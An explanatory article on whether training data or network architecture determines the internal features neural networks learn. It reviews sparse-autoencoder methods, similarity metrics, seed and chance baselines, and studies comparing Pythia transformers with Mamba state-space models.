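# Data versus architecture as the determinant of the features neural networks learn

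## What does it mean for data or architecture to determine features?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, scores the outputs and shifts every weight a little in the direction that improves the score. The network turns input into output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers should represent. Yet researchers often find much the same things inside networks of quite different design, such as units that respond to curves in a photograph. This may be because the networks learned from the same data, or from data with the same regularities, or because their designs steer them towards the same solutions.

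The question goes back to an experiment that held both data and architecture fixed. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four networks were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%), but their internal units matched only in part. In the first layer, 17% of one network's units had no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in a second network. In the fourth layer, 92% had none. Part of the mismatch comes from how the networks divide similar information among their units, since in the first two layers a handful of units in one network could often jointly predict a single unit in the other. Still, chance alone makes a difference when data and architecture are both fixed, so any comparison of the two has to allow for it. The researchers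 proposed repeating the analysis across architectures and training sets as future work.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generalized the idea as universality, the claim that analogous features and connections between them form across models and tasks. They found curve detectors in four well-known image classifiers, and a couple of simple features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. It is also narrower than it looks, because all four classifiers are convolutional networks and both datasets consist of photographs.

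The answer matters in practice to interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. They have done most of their work on language models with one architecture, the transformer. How much of that work stays useful depends on whether findings about one model carry over to others, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Universality*. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" if universality holds. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

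### What a feature is

Olah and colleagues use "feature" to mean a scalar function of the input. It takes an image or a sentence and returns one number, which is high when some property is present and low when it is absent. A feature usually corresponds to a direction. If the activations of a layer form a vector $x$, a direction is another vector $w$ of the same length, and the feature's value is the dot product $w \cdot x$. A single neuron is the special case in which $w$ has one non-zero entry.

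Curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, are a good visual example. These neurons, found in an early layer, respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds best to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle, so when the picture rotates, one neuron's activation falls while that of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rises. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because some neurons respond to such different things, researchers often search for directions that combine many neurons. They now often use sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that find these directions automatically.

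One example from language is whether a number is even or odd. A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, short numbers) and looks up a vector for each. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives only the vector, can tell even numbers from odd ones. If it can, even and odd numbers fall on opposite sides along some direction, even though the model was trained only to predict the next token. A successful probe shows that the information is there in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it.

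### How the architectures work

A network's architecture is its fixed plan, which consists of the types of layers, how they connect, and how information moves between positions (places in an image or tokens in a text). The main families of architecture differ most clearly in how they move information between positions.

A convolutional network applies a small grid of weights, such as five by five, at every position of an image. Each output depends only on a small patch, and since the weights are the same everywhere, a curve in the corner is processed the same way as a curve in the centre. The patches widen over successive layers, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers.

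In a language transformer every token can draw on all the tokens before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the model as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron. The perceptron works on one position at a time. Attention does the moving. For the token at position $i$, an attention head computes

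$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the current vector at position $j$, $W_V$ is a learned matrix that selects what to copy, and the numbers $A_{ij}$, which the head computes from the tokens themselves, set how much to copy from where. A further matrix then writes the result into position $i$.

Each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would give exactly the same model. Its coordinates therefore have no special status, which is another reason to look for directions. The additive design is older than the transformer. Elhage and colleagues trace it to highway networks and LSTMs, and versions of it also appear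 in ResNets, which process images, and in the state-space models described below. An architecture is therefore a set of choices, some of which networks from different families can share.

A vision transformer applies the same kind of blocks to images. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector, adds information about its position and treats the patches as tokens. Any patch can draw on any other from the first layer on, so the architecture does not favour nearby pixels except by grouping them into patches.

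Recurrent networks take a text one token at a time and carry a memory of fixed size. In an LSTM (long short-term memory network) the memory is a vector, and gates, numbers between 0 and 1, set how much of it to keep, how much new material to write and how much to pass on. The gates depend on the network's own previous output through a non-linear function, so the computation has to run step by step. State-space models such as Mamba simplify this. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, with the layer index dropped, the state after token $i$ is

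$$h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $c_i$ comes from a short convolution over the current token and the few before it. The old state enters only through multiplication and addition, so the update is linear in it, while the coefficients vary with the input. Other linear recurrent networks, among them RWKV and Gated DeltaNet, have that property too and differ mainly in how they write to the state. Gated DeltaNet, for instance, keeps a matrix of associations and partly erases an old entry before it stores a new one in its place. All of them have to compress the past, whereas a transformer keeps every earlier token within reach.

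### Data, objective, recipe and inductive bias

Four things shape a trained network: the architecture, the data, the objective and the training recipe. The data are the examples the network trains on, and the objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as accuracy at predicting the next token or naming the object in a picture. The recipe consists of the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the schedule, regularisation, and augmentation (random crops, recolourings and similar changes to the examples). Two models downloaded from the internet often differ in all four.

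The effects of data and objective are especially easy to confuse. If one network learns to classify dogs and another to classify vehicles, they differ in both the images they have seen and the task they were trained on. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, separated the two using synthetic images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. Every network saw the same images, and only the labels changed. At one extreme, one network of a pair learned to name the shape and its partner the digit; at the other, both learned to name shape, digit and colour. Across their experiments, which also varied the share of training examples that two networks had in common, overlap in data and overlap in task were each associated with more similar representations, and the combination had the strongest effect.

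Some factors are hard to classify. Augmentation counts as part of the recipe, although it alters the data. The tokenizer, which determines how text is split into tokens, is part of neither the corpus nor the layers, and Fu and colleagues treat it as a separate factor. Researchers also cannot change the architecture alone. As Wang and colleagues observe, a Mamba model and a transformer cannot start from identical weights, so a comparison between them includes the difference that a new random start would have made anyway. The usual remedy is a seed baseline, which is the overlap between two networks that differ only in random initialisation and data order.

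Architecture influences features mostly through inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images in which shape and colour predicted the label equally well, so a network could rely on either. After training, a probe could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, but shape much less well, in some layers less well than before training. When shape was paired with texture instead, the probe read shape better. Probes of untrained networks with random weights gave the same ranking (colour, shape, texture), and the ranking held in ResNet-50 as well as AlexNet. Hermann and Lampinen hypothesise that this initial readability reflects the inductive bias. However, both networks are convolutional,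 and the ranking presumably depends partly on how the experimenters drew the colours, shapes and textures.

### Three senses of "determine"

People who say that data or architecture determines features can mean quite different things.

The claim that data or architecture determines a feature may mean that changing that factor, with the rest held fixed, changes the feature. Controlled experiments test this directly. It is a modest claim, and it can be true of both data and architecture.

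Saying that data or architecture determines features may mean that it explains most of the variation in feature overlap across a given collection of networks. Feature overlap is the extent to which the features of one network have counterparts in another. In this sense, data and architecture compete, because the more variation one explains, the less is left for the other to explain.

The claim that data or architecture determines a feature may also mean that the factor is necessary for the feature. A single counterexample refutes such a claim. For example, curve detectors appear in four different convolutional classifiers, so none of those four designs is necessary for them, though convolution may be.

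Geneticists have long distinguished between what a trait requires and what makes it vary. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* gives the example of the number of fingers on a human hand, which depends heavily on genes, although much of the variation in that number comes from accidents with power tools and machines. Similarly, if every model in a collection has residual connections, those connections explain none of the variation in overlap, even if some feature could never have formed without them.

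### A worked example

Suppose we train a convolutional network on a photograph collection P and use it as the reference. We then train four more networks, two convolutional and two transformers, on P or on a second photograph collection Q. We score each of the four by how much its features overlap with those of the reference, where 1 means that every feature has a counterpart. The scores in this example are invented.

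| Invented overlap with the reference | Trained on P | Trained on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The 0.80 is the seed baseline. Changing the architecture lowers the value by 0.10 in either column (the main effect of architecture), and changing the data lowers it by 0.05 in either row (the main effect of data), so the two effects are additive.

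Suppose instead that the transformer trained on Q had scored 0.45. Changing the architecture would then lower the score by 0.10 on P and 0.30 on Q. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. One can still report the average drop of 0.20, but neither dataset shows a drop of that size.

In the original table, architecture moves the scores 0.05 to either side of their mean, which contributes $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the variance. Data move them 0.025 to either side and contribute 0.000625. Architecture therefore explains 80% of the variation and data 20%. Now suppose the table also includes a third dataset, a collection of X-ray images, on which the convolutional network scores 0.35 and the transformer 0.25. The earlier scores are the same, and switching architectures still changes the score by exactly 0.10, but data's share rises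 to about 94% and architecture's falls to about 6%. A wider range of architectures would increase architecture's share instead.

Lewontin (1974) raised this problem for genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. The split between them depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled" (quoted in *Diversity and its causes*). No population is obviously the correct one. One could weight all the options equally, choose them to suit the research question or take whatever history has produced, and each choice can give a different share. The effect of a particular swap, such as the 0.10 above, does not depend on what else is in the sample, though with an interaction it does depend on where one makes the swap.

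### The rival views

James Betker makes the bluntest case for data in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), an essay written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Betker writes that, with enough weights and training time, pretty much every model trained on the same dataset converges to the same point. By this account, large convolutional image generators produce the same images as transformer-based ones, and architecture, hyperparameters and optimiser are only ways of using computing power to approximate the dataset. Betker gives no measurements and describes only what models produce. Two networks can compute the same outputs differently, so the essay is at best indirect evidence about features.

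Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also expect convergence, but they credit the world behind the data and not any one dataset. They name three pressures. Fewer representations suffice for many tasks than for few; larger networks are more likely to reach the best one; and deep networks lean towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical version for an idealised world of discrete events, in which every image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. Certain networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. For these, the best possible representation $f$ satisfies

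$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on what goes with what in the world, so a network trained on images and one trained on captions should arrive at the same pattern of similarities. Architecture does not appear in the formula, except through the assumptions that the network can represent the solution and that training finds it.

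Huh and colleagues accept that their proof does not strictly cover cases like real captions, which leave out much of what a picture shows. The alignment they measure between language and vision models rises with the language models' ability but reaches only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. The preference for simplicity in their account is itself an inductive bias, so they do not attribute convergence to data alone. They also mention that available hardware favours some designs over others, which would narrow the range of architectures in any sample of successful models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what the models converge towards, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calls the notion of convergence itself underspecified.

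Those who stress architecture start from what a network represents easily before it has seen any data. Hermann and Lampinen hypothesize that the data may offer several features that would solve the task, and that the network's bias determines which of them it represents. Different architectures can still learn the same features on this view, since two designs can have the same bias. Wang and colleagues, who compare architectures directly, expected models to fall somewhere between identical and totally distinct.

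Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of text. A probe could tell whether a number was even from its vector in a transformer or a Gated DeltaNet, but did no better than chance with an LSTM. The probe also did worse on the transformer when they removed certain patterns from the training text. They conclude that data, architecture and optimiser have to align before the feature forms, which in the terms of the table is an interaction. However, every model they examined, including the LSTM, had a weaker trace of the same regularity, a periodic pattern across the number vectors. A reader who counts that pattern as the feature would conclude that the data mainly determined it.

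## How is feature overlap measured?

Two researchers can compare the same pair of networks and report very different amounts of overlap, because the score depends on what they compare and how they match it across the networks. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing the scores for two unrelated networks and for two copies of the same network.

### From neurons to dictionary entries

The simplest approach is to compare individual neurons, as in the 2015 experiment on four copies of one classifier. Copies have the same layers, so it is clear which neurons to compare. Different architectures lack this correspondence. Wang and colleagues point out that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's perceptrons. They still compared neurons in Mamba-130m and Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and found almost no similarity. Earlier work had found that just 1% to 5%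 of neurons recur even between transformers that differ only in their random start. As with the four classifiers, a poor match between neurons may only mean that the networks divide similar information differently.

Both architectures do have a residual stream, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can break it up in the same way in each. The SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

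$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder vector $w_i^{\text{enc}}$ detects feature $i$, the ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder vector $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i(x)$$

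The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty on the $f_i$, makes most of them zero on any given token. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values.

A feature "fires" on a token when its value is above zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that the bias $b_i$ is always negative in practice. A feature therefore fires only when $x$ lies some distance along its direction, whereas a direction with no bias is active on half of the space. In a working SAE, most features should fire on far fewer than half of all tokens.

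These equations don't refer to attention or recurrence, which makes the units comparable. Wang and colleagues gave both models dictionaries of 24,576 entries for activation vectors of 768 numbers. They acknowledge that an SAE may miss some features and merge others. If one network's SAE misses a feature that both networks have, the feature will appear to belong only to the other network.

### Matching features one at a time

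To measure feature overlap between two models, researchers run the same text through both and compare when the features fire. This is easiest if the models split text into the same tokens, as Pythia and Mamba do. Researchers cannot compare the models' decoder vectors directly, because the coordinates of the two residual streams are unrelated.

Wang and colleagues use best-match correlation. For feature $i$ of model A, with activations $u_i$ over all the tokens, they search the features $v_j$ of model B for the highest Pearson correlation:

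$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}[(u_i - \bar{u}_i)(v_j - \bar{v}_j)]}{\sigma(u_i)\,\sigma(v_j)}$$

The score lets many features of A share the same best match in B. It also depends on the direction of the search, and Wang and colleagues got higher values from Mamba to Pythia than from Pythia to Mamba. The score also reflects more than shared meaning. When Wang and colleagues inspected pairs by hand, correlations near 1 mostly belonged to simple features that fire on a single token. Pairs with a more complex common theme tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each example.

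Jaccard overlap discards the strength of firing altogether. If $A$ is the set of tokens on which one feature fires and $B$ the set for the other, then

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two features that each fire on 1,000 tokens reach a Jaccard overlap of 0.35 if they fire together on about 519 tokens. Very weak activations count as much as strong ones. If two features are statistically independent, their Jaccard overlap still rises with their firing rates, while their correlation stays at zero.

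When both SAEs come from the same model, their decoder vectors do share coordinates, and researchers can match the dictionaries one to one. They look for the pairing $\pi$ that maximises the total cosine similarity,

$$\max_\pi \sum_i \cos\!\left(w_i^{\text{dec}},\, w'^{\,\text{dec}}_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

and an efficient procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds it. Every feature gets a partner this way, however poor, so the pairing has to come with a threshold. It also ignores cases in which one feature in the first dictionary corresponds to two narrower ones in the second. In practice, forcing the matches to be one to one makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared it with simply taking the nearest feature and got almost identical sets of matched features.

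### Comparing whole representations

Other measures skip the features and compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two networks, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so two networks can share hundreds of minor features and still score low. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, point out that this distorts comparisons between transformers, whose activations vary mostly along one direction, and Mamba models, whose activations are more spread out. They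 first whiten the activations, which gives every direction the same variance.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each of $n$ inputs, one lists the $k$ inputs whose activations are closest in each network and computes the average share that the lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

The nearest-neighbour measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and how the distant inputs are arranged. Neither this measure nor CKA identifies which features two networks share. Networks can score high even if their SAE dictionaries differ, and they can have many matching features despite a low CKA.

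### The seed baseline

SAEs add a second source of chance differences, because each SAE has its own random initial weights in addition to those of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated this source by training several SAEs on the same model's activations, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the SAEs' initial weights. They ran the one-to-one matching once on encoder vectors and once on decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

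In a dictionary of 131,000 entries for one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared between SAEs. In a dictionary of about 33,000 entries for Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear, accurate explanations, so an interpretable feature may not appear in another SAE.

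The 0.7 threshold matters because, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, encoder and decoder matching can agree on a partner even when the feature hasn't been recovered in any strong sense. The paper's proof that features should eventually align assumes that every best solution contains the same features, though possibly in a different order. The results of Paulo and Belrose give reason to doubt that assumption.

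Gerasimov and colleagues got a milder result with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They matched features using only decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, and found that a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Most features recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and masking them changed the model's next-token predictions only modestly.

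The unstable features did not recur individually across SAEs, but as a group they spanned much the same subspace each time. Two SAEs may therefore find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. Matching features one by one counts this as a difference, so it understates how much two models share.

The gap between 30% and 75% probably has several causes. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls with larger dictionaries and rises with longer training, and that SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable than TopK ones. The models, layers and matching rules also differed between the experiments. A seed baseline from one experiment therefore can't simply be reused in another.

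Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that mattered most to a model's predictions were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. They ranked features by how much the predictions worsened when they removed each one from the reconstruction of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In five models, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 features recurred in a second SAE, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary.

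The cause was a single direction that held most of the variance in the activations. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run learned a different combination. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, sharing among the top 50 features in the affected models rose to between 73% and 99.5%. Sharing across whole dictionaries was still between 44% and 68%. Anyone who compares architectures using only the most important features could therefore mistake a side effect of the SAE for a difference between the models.

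A fair comparison needs a seed baseline for the SAE and another for the model. Wang and colleagues measured both. Their average correlation between architectures was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained with different seeds and 0.81 between two SAEs trained on the same model. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 therefore appears even when the architecture is the same, which leaves little for architecture to explain.

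### The chance baseline

The other reference point is the score that unrelated features or representations would get. This score is often well above zero and depends on the shape of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways that network shape inflates similarity scores.

The first is width. Suppose that the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are independent random vectors with $d$ dimensions, each with variance 1. The true covariance between any dimension of $X$ and any dimension of $Y$ is zero, but an estimate from $n$ inputs is off by a small random amount. CKA squares these $d^2$ errors and adds them up, giving an expected total of $d^2/(n-1)$. After normalisation, the chance score is about $d/(n+d)$, or roughly $d/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. With 768 dimensions, two unrelated representations would score about 0.07 on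 10,000 inputs and 0.43 on 1,000.

Mutual nearest neighbours is much less affected by this problem because its chance score is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. With $k = 10$ neighbours and $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, that is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues reported an alignment of 0.16 between language and vision models, which is low on a scale from 0 to 1 but many times the chance score for a single pair of layers.

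The second source of inflation is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and it rises with the number of pairs. In simulations with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found higher best scores for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2. Searches over SAE features raise a similar concern. Wang and colleagues searched 24 layers of Mamba for matches but only 12 of the second Pythia model, so the comparison between architectures had twice as many candidates as its seed baseline. The advantage may well be small, but nobody has measured it.

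Width and depth are part of a network's architecture, so uncorrected scores can create an apparent effect of architecture out of nothing. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling. They keep $X$ as it is, put the rows of $Y$ in random order so that they no longer belong to the same inputs, and compute the score again, 200 times in their simulations. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the same maximum in every shuffle. The threshold $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and the calibrated score is

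$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, for example, becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They found no evidence of wider convergence, which is weaker than finding evidence against it. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of data and architecture,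 because the models differed in both.

Shuffling also gives a baseline for matches between individual features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applied an output-based test to matched features from two SAEs. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 out of 512 matched pairs passed. When the paper kept the same SAEs and shuffled only the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell that even 54 out of 512 is well above chance.

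### A worked case: 99.98% alignment

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the strongest evidence yet that architecture hardly matters. They compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia, using activations from about the middle of each model. For Pythia they used a public SAE with 32,768 features, and for Mamba they trained their own with 12,288. They counted a feature as firing on a token if its value was above zero, then matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature whose set of firing tokens had the highest Jaccard overlap with its own.

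Nagaraj and colleagues called a Mamba feature aligned if its best score was above 0.35. By that rule, 12,285 of the 12,288 features (99.98%) were aligned. They conclude that the statistical structure of language, not the architecture, is the dominant influence on which concepts a model forms.

Nagaraj and colleagues also looked at the exceptions. One fires strongly on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another on the slashes in web addresses. A third responds to a jumble of slashes, hyphens and capitalised foreign words, while its nearest Pythia feature responds to line breaks after a time of day in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size memory forces it to combine unrelated bits of formatting in one feature, but present this as a hypothesis because it rests on a single pair.

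How many features count as aligned depends heavily on the threshold. All the best-match scores lay between 0.234 and 0.412, so none of the features would have counted as aligned at a threshold of 0.42, and all of them would have at 0.23. Nagaraj and colleagues chose 0.35 after seeing this range, and they say that their categories describe their data and are not absolute standards. The two features in the best-matched pair fired together on only 41% of the tokens on which either fired.

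The dictionaries' unequal sizes are another problem, which they also acknowledge. Each Mamba feature had 32,768 candidate matches, which favours high scores. Mamba's smaller dictionary, rather than its architecture, could also have caused unrelated patterns to merge. They reply that the merged patterns are all of a similar kind, mainly formatting, but concede that this argument is only qualitative.

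The most serious gap is the missing chance baseline. Suppose that two features are unrelated, and that one fires on a share $p$ of tokens and the other on a share $q$. They will coincide on a share $pq$, and at least one of them will fire on $p + q - pq$, so their expected overlap is

$$J = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

If both fire on 55% of tokens, this gives $0.3025 / 0.7975 \approx 0.38$. Two features with nothing to do with each other would then count as aligned. The result is completely different for features that fire rarely:

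| Share of tokens on which each feature fires | Expected Jaccard overlap of unrelated features |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.001 |
| 4.5% | 0.023 |
| 35% | 0.21 |
| 55% | 0.38 |

The interpretation therefore depends on the firing rates, but Nagaraj and colleagues report neither these nor the average number of features active on a token. For Pythia, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes what is probably the same public SAE, with an average of 68 of its 32,768 features, or about 0.2%, active per token. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, lists a firing rate of 0.209% for one feature from the same family of SAEs and 4.453% for another, though both come from other layers.

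The result could still be due to chance despite these low rates. The expected overlap of two unrelated features cannot exceed the lower of their firing rates, so both must fire on at least 35% of tokens for it to reach 0.35. With an average of 68 features active per token, up to 194 Pythia features could fire this often. Even one might be enough to produce the result, because any number of Mamba features can have the same best match.

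The Mamba scores are harder to explain by chance. Nearly all of the Mamba features would have to fire on at least 35% of tokens, so about 4,300 would be active at once to describe a vector of 768 numbers. The SAE would then not be sparse, as it is meant to be, which could happen if the penalty on activity was too weak. But if the SAE was properly sparse, scores of 0.35 would be far above chance and would reflect a real, if partial, correspondence.

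The scores give some reason to suspect the first explanation. A feature that never fires would score zero, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes such dead features as a major obstacle in training SAEs, but the lowest score here was 0.234. There were no near-perfect matches either, although Wang and colleagues found many single-token features with correlations close to 1 between Mamba and a slightly larger Pythia. Even two SAEs trained on the same model usually leave many features without a good match. If most of the Mamba features fired on a large share of tokens, that would explain the lack of both very good and very bad matches, which would otherwise be odd for two architectures. The examples of narrow features don't rule this out, because they come from the strongest activations and the analysis also counted weak ones.

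Nagaraj and colleagues propose estimating chance from random pairs of features in future work. That would set the baseline too low, because each of their scores is the best of 32,768 comparisons. A better control would shuffle the tokens in one model's firing record and repeat the entire search. This keeps every firing rate the same and removes only the correspondence between the models.

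## Do transformers and state-space models learn the same features from the same text?

Researchers usually study this question by comparing Pythia transformers with Mamba state-space models. Both families were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and split text into the same tokens. Most of the features researchers have found in Pythia have a counterpart in Mamba. But the two families store some information in different places, and their activations as a whole have very different shapes.

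### Matching Pythia's features with Mamba's

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130m. About 30 million of Pythia's parameters are in a second table of token vectors that Mamba doesn't have, so the models are otherwise closer in size than their names suggest. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12. Mamba models have about twice as many blocks as transformers of similar size because each Mamba block replaces both an attention layer and a perceptron.

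Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after each block of Pythia and Mamba and ran a million tokens of web text through both models. For each of Pythia's roughly 295,000 features, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the most similar activations. The correlation between a feature and its best match averaged 0.74, and it exceeded 0.95 for more than 30% of the features.

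Individual neurons did not match across models, which shows that picking the best of many candidates doesn't automatically produce high correlations. This is mild evidence that the matches between SAE features aren't due to chance. It is a rough check, because neurons fire much more often than SAE features and there were fewer of them to search.

The average of 0.74 is only 0.02 below the seed baseline from a second Pythia model. But an average can hide large differences in individual features, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted the seed baseline feature by feature:

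$$\Delta_i = \rho_i^{\,\text{Pythia}\to\text{Mamba}} - \rho_i^{\,\text{Pythia}\to\text{second Pythia}}$$

Suppose that a feature for legal disputes in one Pythia model has a best correlation of 0.55 in Mamba and 0.56 in a second Pythia. The change of architecture then accounts for only 0.01 of the drop from a perfect correlation, even though 0.55 looks like a poor match.

For more than 60% of features the difference was close to zero, and for 90% it was between −0.22 and 0.14. The remaining 10% amount to almost 30,000 features. They are hard to interpret, because two extra Pythia models would also differ in how well they match the original. A third Pythia would show how much of the difference comes from random starts alone, but Wang and colleagues used only one extra seed.

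The subtraction is useful because complex features matched less well than simple ones in both Mamba and the second Pythia. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from the ten examples that activated it most strongly. The scale ran from 1, for a feature that fires on a single token, to 5, for one that responds to a theme such as togetherness in many contexts. Correlations also fell in later layers, where features tend to be more complex. Features with correlations below 0.2 mostly followed no recognisable pattern.

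Simple features therefore contribute a lot to the average of 0.74, and finding some of them in both models is unsurprising. Both models look up a separate vector for every token, so a feature that fires only on an opening bracket is almost built in.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) splits the change that each layer makes to the residual stream into a part that depends only on the token's own vector and a remainder. In both transformers and state-space models, the full change pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the token-only part. But the larger the error from leaving out the remainder, the more the model's output tended to change. Differences in how the two architectures move information between tokens should appear mostly in the remainder, so comparing whole residual streams may understate how differently they work.

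Matching features also tend to appear at about the same relative depth. If a feature is in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers, its match is most likely to be around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. But when Wang and colleagues searched Pythia for matches to Mamba's features, Mamba's first seven layers tended to match Pythia's first three, so a somewhat larger share of Mamba's layers represents simple features. They also use this to explain why correlations are higher from Mamba to Pythia than the reverse.

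The ordering by depth doesn't seem to require a shared corpus. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares larger transformers from different developers. A text has similar nearest neighbours in layer 10 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the same is true of Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40. Within a single model, a text's nearest neighbours can be completely different in early and late layers.

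Wang and colleagues repeated the feature comparison with RWKV-169M, another linear recurrent network, and found similar results with slightly lower correlations. They suspect that SAE training or some unknown factor caused the drop, and they don't claim that Mamba is more like a transformer than RWKV is.

### Information that arrives one token late

Wang and colleagues also studied induction, the ability to complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in a text. If "Ada Byron" has appeared and "Ada" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "Byron". In a transformer, two attention heads are mainly responsible for this. At the first mention, one head copies "Ada" into the vector at "Byron". When "Ada" appears again, the other head attends to the position containing that copied information, and the model predicts the token there.

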